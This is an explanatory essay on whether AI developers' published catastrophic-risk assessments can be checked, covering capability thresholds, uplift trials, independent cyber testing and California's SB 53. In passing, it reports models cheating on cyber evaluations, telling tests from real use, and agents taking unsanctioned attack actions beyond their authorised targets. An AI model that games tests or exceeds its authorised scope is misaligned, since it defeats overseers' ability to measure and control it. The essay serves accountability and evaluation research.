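# Holding AI developers to account for their public statements about catastrophic risk

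## What do AI developers publish about catastrophic misuse risk?

Catastrophic misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI model to cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish their own assessments of this risk, mainly in system cards. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report how it tested the model, what safeguards it put in place and how it judges the risk.

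Outsiders depend heavily on these documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, and in it the company states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. So the firm that sells the models also does most of the testing and decides what the results mean. If its assessment is false, misleading or poorly supported, it matters which law the firm has broken, who can enforce that law and how anyone would find out. A developer can call a dangerous model safe or describe a model as more dangerous than it is.

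### How developers assess a model

Developers try to measure uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

The assessment starts from the developer's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic's main framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. Both contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards.

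Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could take such a weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of them.

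For cyberattacks, OpenAI distinguishes a High level from a Critical one. A model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

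Anthropic also describes its tests of Mythos 5. It had panels of experts probe the model at each stage of weapon development and score how much it helped, a practice known as red teaming. In a chemical uplift trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. Automated tests covered narrower skills, such as designing RNA sequences, where Anthropic compared the model with 57 human participants. Much of this work used a version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

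The result that pointed most strongly towards CB-2 came from a harmless stand-in task. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence of rice against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Three pairs had a specialist in plant disease and three had a generalist. Two of the generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

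Anthropic's specialists write up such findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model crosses a threshold and, separately, how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. A model can cross a threshold and still go on sale if the developer judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk low.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI concluded in 2026

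Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These conclusions are compatible only because of how Anthropic words CB-2. Anthropic judged the model too weak at open-ended ideas, and at recovering from critical errors, to replace most world-class experts. But it judged that the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. Anthropic therefore released the model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers, which are automated filters that detect dangerous topics and block the request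 or pass it to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters, was released to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic rated the remaining catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

The company reached the same two findings for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons and concludes, in the model card summary on its Transparency Hub, that it falls short of the threshold for new ones. Expert red teamers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological abilities of the smaller Claude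 Haiku 5.5, and reasoned that it could not meet CB-2 because more capable models did not. A mistake about the stronger models would therefore carry over to several published assessments.

OpenAI's conclusion about its model GPT-6 Astra changed within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released it two days later.

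OpenAI gathered more evidence between the two dates. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, Astra also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

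Both announcements may have been accurate when they were made. Someone who thought the August statement was misleading would need evidence that OpenAI already had results that settled the matter. To show that the September statement was wrong, they would have to argue that Astra fell short of the definition. That argument has some basis, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the September post describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, alongside benchmark scores. OpenAI had to use judgement to infer "many" from those results.

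### Four kinds of statement

A system card mixes sentences that differ a good deal in how anyone could prove them false.

Some published statements are factual claims about what the developer did or found. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the test logs could check those figures. Such claims are sometimes wrong. In a correction dated 25 June, Anthropic acknowledged that the Mythos 5 card had described a grading change on BenchCAD, a capability test unrelated to weapons, that was not yet part of the runs behind its published scores. A correct figure can also mislead if readers assume that a model would refuse determined attackers as often as it refused requests in the developer's own tests.

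Statements of practice are claims that the developer follows a rule or applies a safeguard. Anthropic states that it applies to Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as to Fable 5. Configuration records would show whether it does. Sweeping words make such claims easier to break. OpenAI wrote in August that it had put "universal monitoring" in place across all uses in which Astra acts as an agent, including training, so a single unmonitored training run would make the sentence false. (That monitoring guards largely against a model acting on its own, which is a different danger from misuse.)

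Risk judgements are conclusions drawn from evidence, such as OpenAI's belief that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 does not cross CB-2. Two competent people could read the same logs and disagree, depending on how much weight they give to a model's weaknesses and what they think "sufficiently" means. When Anthropic calls a misuse risk "low" in the passages above, it gives no probability, which makes the claim hard to refute.

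The developer also writes the standard it judges itself against. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, part of a service that tracks changes in company policies, records that the CB-2 threshold formerly focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy instead asks whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new wording narrower. He accepts that it describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances, which would have put the model much closer to the threshold under the old wording. The statement "does not cross CB-2" can therefore be accurate under the policy's text and still reassure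 a casual reader too much.

Warnings are statements that a model, or AI in general, is or may become dangerous. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". The likely error in a warning is exaggeration. Warnings are often about what could happen, so the absence of an attack does not show that the danger was unreal or that the warning was justified.

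Many sentences belong to more than one kind. Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors is both a judgement drawn from trials and a warning. Anyone challenging such a sentence has to identify which part can be settled from records. The date also matters, because developers edit these documents after publication. OpenAI (2026) lists two additions to the Astra card in late September alone.

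### Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

Finding that a model is dangerous costs its developer money, and a milder assessment avoids part of that cost and gets the product out sooner. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. It also warned customers that the new safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake and slow or stop their work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic conceded that Fable 5's filters were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

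Critics who worry that developers understate risk focus on the reasons given for reassuring conclusions. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, was not persuaded by the failed experiments that counted in the model's favour, because a smart user would notice a fault, fix it and try again. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* is an outside assessment of the public evidence behind the finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It discusses Anthropic's reliance on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Both critics show how much depends on choices that a company makes for itself when it has a product to release, though neither shows that Anthropic shaded a conclusion to sell a model.

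David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has made the opposite charge since May 2025, that developers exaggerate the risk. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, collects his remarks. Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking headlines with the most sensational version of legitimate concerns, and cited the company's warnings about biological weapons. In October 2025 he called this a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would favour it over smaller rivals. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, adds that fear helps a company with closed models because it casts suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wilcox's article is an opinion piece whose evidence is mostly about lobbying and motive,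 and it does not test any particular claim about what a model can do.

Other critics suspect that these warnings are advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet in April 2026 that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was probably less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, and pointed to similar doubts from the security expert Heidy Khlaaf. Marcus had not been able to use the model, so his bet is weak evidence about Mythos. His stronger point, which he credits to a friend, is that outsiders cannot tell real concern from marketing. Marcus concludes from this suspicion that government oversight is necessary, although the same suspicion leads Sacks to oppose new regulation.

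Amodei answered his critics in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker blamed his warnings for a public backlash against data centres. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Amodei said his messages had covered risks and benefits about equally. He said that equating regulation with regulatory capture was an oversimplification, because many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a constraint on corporate power. Sacks replied that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

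The writer Scott Alexander gave a fuller defence in October in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. He also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies; Amodei, he writes, was discussing the danger in 2013. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and it counts heavily against the idea of a plot. But it does little to show whether a given sentence in a system card is accurate, because it mostly concerns AI that escapes human control, and a sincere person can still overstate how much one model would help a bioterrorist.

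The two incentives can affect the same document. Anthropic makes Mythos 5 easier to release by placing it below CB-2, but also advertises the model's power by adding that it could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. A reader cannot tell from the company's interest alone whether a given sentence is biased, or in which direction.

### What accountability needs

To hold a developer to account for such statements, a legal system needs a duty to publish, a penalty for false statements and someone able to check them. If the law only punished false statements, a cautious company would publish less, since a developer that stays silent about biological weapons has said nothing false. A duty to publish, such as the one California began to impose in 2026, rules out silence, but a company can still comply while understating the risk unless the law also penalises false or misleading statements.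 The penalty has to cover risk judgements as well as test scores, because readers act on the judgements. Whoever enforces it needs the test logs, the safeguard settings and the internal discussion behind those judgements, nearly all of which the developer holds.

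## Can outsiders check these assessments?

Someone who doubts a system card and cannot see the developer's internal records can either check whether the published evidence supports the conclusion or get access to the model and test it. Outsiders have had some success checking claims about cyberattacks, where a British government body has run its own tests. On biological weapons, they have mostly found gaps in a developer's reasoning, which do not prove that its conclusion is wrong.

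### From a test score to a claim about harm

Suppose a model outscores most experts on a written test about laboratory work. To conclude that the model is dangerous, the developer has to assume that the test covers skills an attacker would lack, that a novice could get the same answers from the model, that the answers would be useful at a laboratory bench, and that the attacker has no other easy way to get them. People disagree about each of these assumptions. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a dispute in which one side worries because models score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad participants, and the other replies that such tests measure knowledge of facts anyone could have found on Google.

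Developers cannot ask people to build real weapons, so they use proxy tasks, harmless exercises that stand in for the dangerous work. The choice of proxy can change the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, using models from about the same period, and found that those with and without AI models completed the main work at nearly the same rate. A developer could therefore accurately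 cite the first trial to warn people or the second to reassure them.

Readers also need a human baseline, meaning the score that people get on the same test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found that Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human baseline for its chemical and biological tests. The company compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken one test in a harder format.

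The format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI reported in a system card that its model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later asked both models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's figure was accurate, and SecureBio had not published its preferred method when the card came out. But a reader who concluded from the card that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would have been wrong.

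Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let models process up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) in its simulated cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model kept improving as it used more tokens, up to that limit, and would probably have improved beyond it. A tester with a smaller token budget would have underestimated the model. Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches an answer by a shortcut may look more skilled than it is. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use (quoted in Mowshowitz,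 *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Finally, a developer may not explain how it chose the result that would count as dangerous. For a 2025 trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set the threshold at five times uplift. The post *AI and biological risk* reports the research group Epoch AI's complaint that outsiders could not tell where such thresholds came from. A reader could check whether the model scored below five but had no way to judge whether five was the right threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

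OpenAI's reasoning about o3 had a similar gap. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, the model scored near the ceiling on one and matched or clearly beat experts on the other three, yet OpenAI judged it to be only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the critic Zach Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not explain how it reached this view or what results would have changed its mind.

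Reassuring statements are the hardest to support. One successful attack in a fair test shows that a model can carry out that attack. To show that it cannot, testers would need to know that no better prompt, extra tool or larger budget would have changed the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 is a negative claim of this kind, although Anthropic based it on expert judgement as well as test scores.

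Some critics would give the tests little weight in policy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged governments to develop better-controlled and more realistic assessments before making weak ones compulsory. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* replies that trials with human participants would be the strongest evidence, but that tests have an important place below them. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the answer. Its position is still reasonable for a regulator, who can treat an alarming score as grounds for asking questions. A score is much weaker as proof that a published risk judgement was false.

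### A trial that fits opposite claims

Even a large trial with human participants may not settle the matter. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

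The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

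They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{success rate with AI}}{\text{success rate with the internet alone}}$$

for a typical task of this type. If R is 1, AI gives no uplift. The estimate was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the model's assumptions, R has a 95% probability of lying in that range. If novices with only the internet completed a task 20% of the time, for example, the range would run from about 15% to about 52% for novices with AI.

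Suppose one developer announces that mid-2025 models gave novices no uplift, and another announces that they doubled novices' chances of success. These claims put R at 1 and 2 respectively. Both values lie inside the interval, so a regulator with all the data from this trial could not prove either developer wrong. The two claims are not equally well supported, because the researchers put the probability that R is above 1 at 85.5%, which favours some uplift. A claim that AI tripled success would fall outside the interval.

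Developers could also quote true results selectively. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at one of the tasks, compared with 62.5% of those without it. A company that quoted only these figures would leave a very different impression from one that quoted only 5.2% and 6.6%, though both would be quoting accurate numbers. A critic could expose this selection because Hong and colleagues published the full set of results, but a developer that runs its own trial may publish less.

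Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker might have to. On the other hand, they may have used the models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who had the same kind of help. The models in Hong's trial are also too old for its result to confirm or refute a 2026 system card. But developers' own trials are often far smaller. The chemical trial of Mythos 5 had ten participants, so chance could affect its result even more.

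### What developers disclose

Several reviewers have compared what developers publish with what readers need to judge it. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, because published evaluations often left out information that outsiders needed to assess their quality. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover matters such as how the developer graded answers, elicited the model's ability and interpreted the results.

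Reed and colleagues applied it to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. For most tests, two reviewers scored the card separately and the whole team settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least in part by one or more cards, and only 8 were met in full by any card. Scores for individual tests were lower. Anthropic met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part for its best-documented test, while Google DeepMind met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

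None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. In particular, none stated concretely what evidence would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. Anyone challenging a conclusion must therefore propose a standard, which the developer can reject. The companies also gave no example questions and no full account of their elicitation.

These findings describe practice in 2025, which has since improved in some respects. For instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 card includes a human comparison for at least one biology task. The review leaves out red teaming and trials with human participants, which the Mythos 5 assessment relied on heavily. McCaslin worked on both the standard and the review, so the review is not an independent test of whether the standard's criteria are the right ones. A developer could also meet every criterion while reporting incorrect figures.

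Other critiques in 2025 suggested that the published evidence was too thin to establish that a model was safe or to convince a determined sceptic that it was dangerous. Stein-Perlman argued, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that companies usually did not explain why strong results on biological and cyber tests indicated safety. He also thought that weak elicitation led companies to underestimate their models, and that they disclosed too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, found that models quickly reached the ceiling of public tests and that it was unclear what this implied about real danger. They added that existing evaluations did not fully answer the people most sceptical of AI-driven biological risk.

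The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent and much broader review, which grades nine developers using 37 indicators. It was published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for the three areas closest to system cards.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
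|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine developers did better on information sharing than on risk assessment, and Meta got the same grade for both. No company got more than a C+ on risk assessment. The overall grades also cover current harms, governance and existential safety, so they are a poor guide to claims about catastrophic misuse. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. A B+ for sharing information also does not show that the information is correct.

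The index also tracks changes to companies' voluntary promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Comparing promises with conduct can catch a company that breaks a promise, but not one that rewrites the promise first, because that company can still truthfully say it follows its own rules. Outsiders therefore have to keep old versions of the policy as well as read the current one.

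### What the UK AI Security Institute could confirm

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed "a leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. AISI ran its own tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

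AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given network access. That supports a substantial part of Anthropic's warning. But AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. OpenAI's definition of Critical capability depends on attacks against hardened targets, so success in a simulation like this would not show that a model had reached that level.

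A failed test was just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the network. AISI later found that the stronger version Anthropic had given to its partners completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as Epoch AI notes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's forecasts also became outdated quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

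Epoch AI used AISI's results and other public evidence to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so this half of Anthropic's claim holds up well. Some sceptics had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of it.

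Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, after companies began using Mythos Preview to search their software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for that work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but did not settle how much better it was at finding flaws. Marcus's suspicion that Anthropic had overstated the danger therefore has some support as far as finding flaws is concerned, but little otherwise.

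Outside evidence about GPT-6 Astra is harder to inspect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. This fits OpenAI's decision to call Astra Critical. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws might still be open to attack, so readers have to trust its account.

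Astra's record also shows that two accurate tests can support different conclusions, though this example concerns loss of control, not misuse. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Later that month AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests were different, so AISI's finding does not make the 0% false, but a perfect score in one setting proves little about another. OpenAI had already acknowledged, in a 9 September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

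Independent testing can itself be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while it was comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. This was also a loss of control rather than misuse, but it matters for any plan to check misuse claims, because more outside testers would mean more places that have to contain a dangerous model securely.

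For biological and chemical weapons, the public has no comparable check. AISI works in these fields, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a survey of trends that drew on two years of testing in cyber, chemistry and biology. But judging by their titles and summaries, none of the posts on AISI's blog in 2026, up to late November, reported a test of how much a particular general-purpose model would help someone make such a weapon. Its two October posts on biology covered specialised protein models and whether coding agents could rebuild biological software. Developers share details of their evaluations privately with bodies such as AISI, as Reed and colleagues note, and there are security reasons not to publish everything. So someone outside Anthropic may well have examined the CB-2 judgement closely, but a reader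 of the system card cannot repeat that examination.

Even evaluators invited by a developer often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). These limits make it easier to miss a dangerous ability. The paper describes three levels of access. The lowest lets evaluators use a model with minimal information about it, while the highest lets them examine its internal workings with comprehensive information. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' access to the model and their conflicts of interest. When outside experts find no serious danger but their access is not reported, readers cannot tell how thoroughly the experts were able to test the model.

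## When is a false risk statement illegal under US state AI laws?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk since 1 January 2026. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under SB 53, a false risk statement can be illegal even if it harmed nobody. Whether a developer is held liable depends largely on what it knew, how it worded its own rules and whether California's Attorney General decides to sue.

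### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A machine performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would take about three years to reach that threshold. Later training counts toward the total, so a model that took $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to build and another $2 \times 10^{25}$ to refine exceeds it. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

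The Act defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
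- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift. A developer could defend a reassuring claim by showing that its model only repeats information found in a textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

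SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a large gap because, on a plain reading, it excludes cyberattacks in which humans supervise the model. For example, it would not cover an attack in which a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in a bank's systems, directed each step itself and caused $2 billion of damage. A developer that falsely claimed its model was no use to human hackers could argue that it had said nothing about catastrophic risk. An earlier draft of the bill covered such attacks because it included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". As enacted, SB 53 applies much more easily to claims about biological and chemical misuse than to claims about human-directed hacking.

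### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from models it uses internally. The Act sets no thresholds and prescribes no tests, so the developer chooses its own.

A company that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer need only give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that a system card containing this information is enough.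 Companies that already published detailed cards therefore had little to change.

This duty requires much less than reviewers have asked for. SB 53 does not require a developer to say what evidence would disprove its conclusion or how it drew out the model's full ability, two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in 2025. The law encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

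A company does not have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

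Developers may also redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it later. But this duty to keep records covers only redacted information, not the test logs and internal discussion behind a summary that the developer published in full.

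### What the ban on false statements covers

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework.

The ban covers any public statement a developer makes about its own models or conduct, including in interviews and social media posts as well as the documents that the Act requires. It does not cover a chief executive's exaggerations about the danger of AI in general or of a competitor's model. Much of what critics such as David Sacks object to is general warning, so it falls outside the ban.

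The Act appears to cover a company's false warning about its own model, because the wording does not distinguish between overstating and understating risk. A company accused of exaggeration might reply that the Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk, so a warning about a danger that barely exists is not "about catastrophic risk". The text does not rule out this reading, although it would oddly make the most baseless warnings the least likely to break the law.

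Factual statements and statements of practice are the easiest to test against this ban, because the developer's own records can show that they are false.

The falsehood must also be material, a term the Act does not define. In ordinary legal use, a statement is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on it. The error about BenchCAD in Anthropic's Mythos 5 card concerned a test unrelated to weapons, so it would probably not be material. The Act also bans misleading statements, so a developer that quotes its results selectively may still violate it even if its words are literally true.

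Risk judgements depend mostly on the exception. The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold. Imagine that a company announces that its model cannot replace the specialists needed to build a new biological weapon, and that this turns out to be wrong:

- If its scientists had weighed the evidence carefully and most of them agreed with the conclusion, the company is probably safe.
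- If its managers sincerely believed the conclusion but had ignored clear results against it, they acted in good faith but not reasonably, and the exception fails.
- If the published reasoning was respectable but the managers privately believed the opposite, the statement was not in good faith, and the exception fails again.

An outsider could not tell these situations apart from the system card alone. The Attorney General would need emails, drafts and meeting minutes. The Act gives the office no special power to demand these, so the office would have to use its general powers of investigation or rely on insiders, whom the Act protects when they report violations. The Act also does not specify who has to prove that a statement was made in good faith.

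The exception depends on the circumstances in which the developer made the statement, so evidence that emerges later does not make an honest and reasonable judgement illegal. SB 53 also does not expressly require a developer to correct a transparency report when better evidence arrives, unless the developer releases a substantially modified model. But a developer that repeats the old claim after learning that it is wrong makes a new statement, and will find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith.

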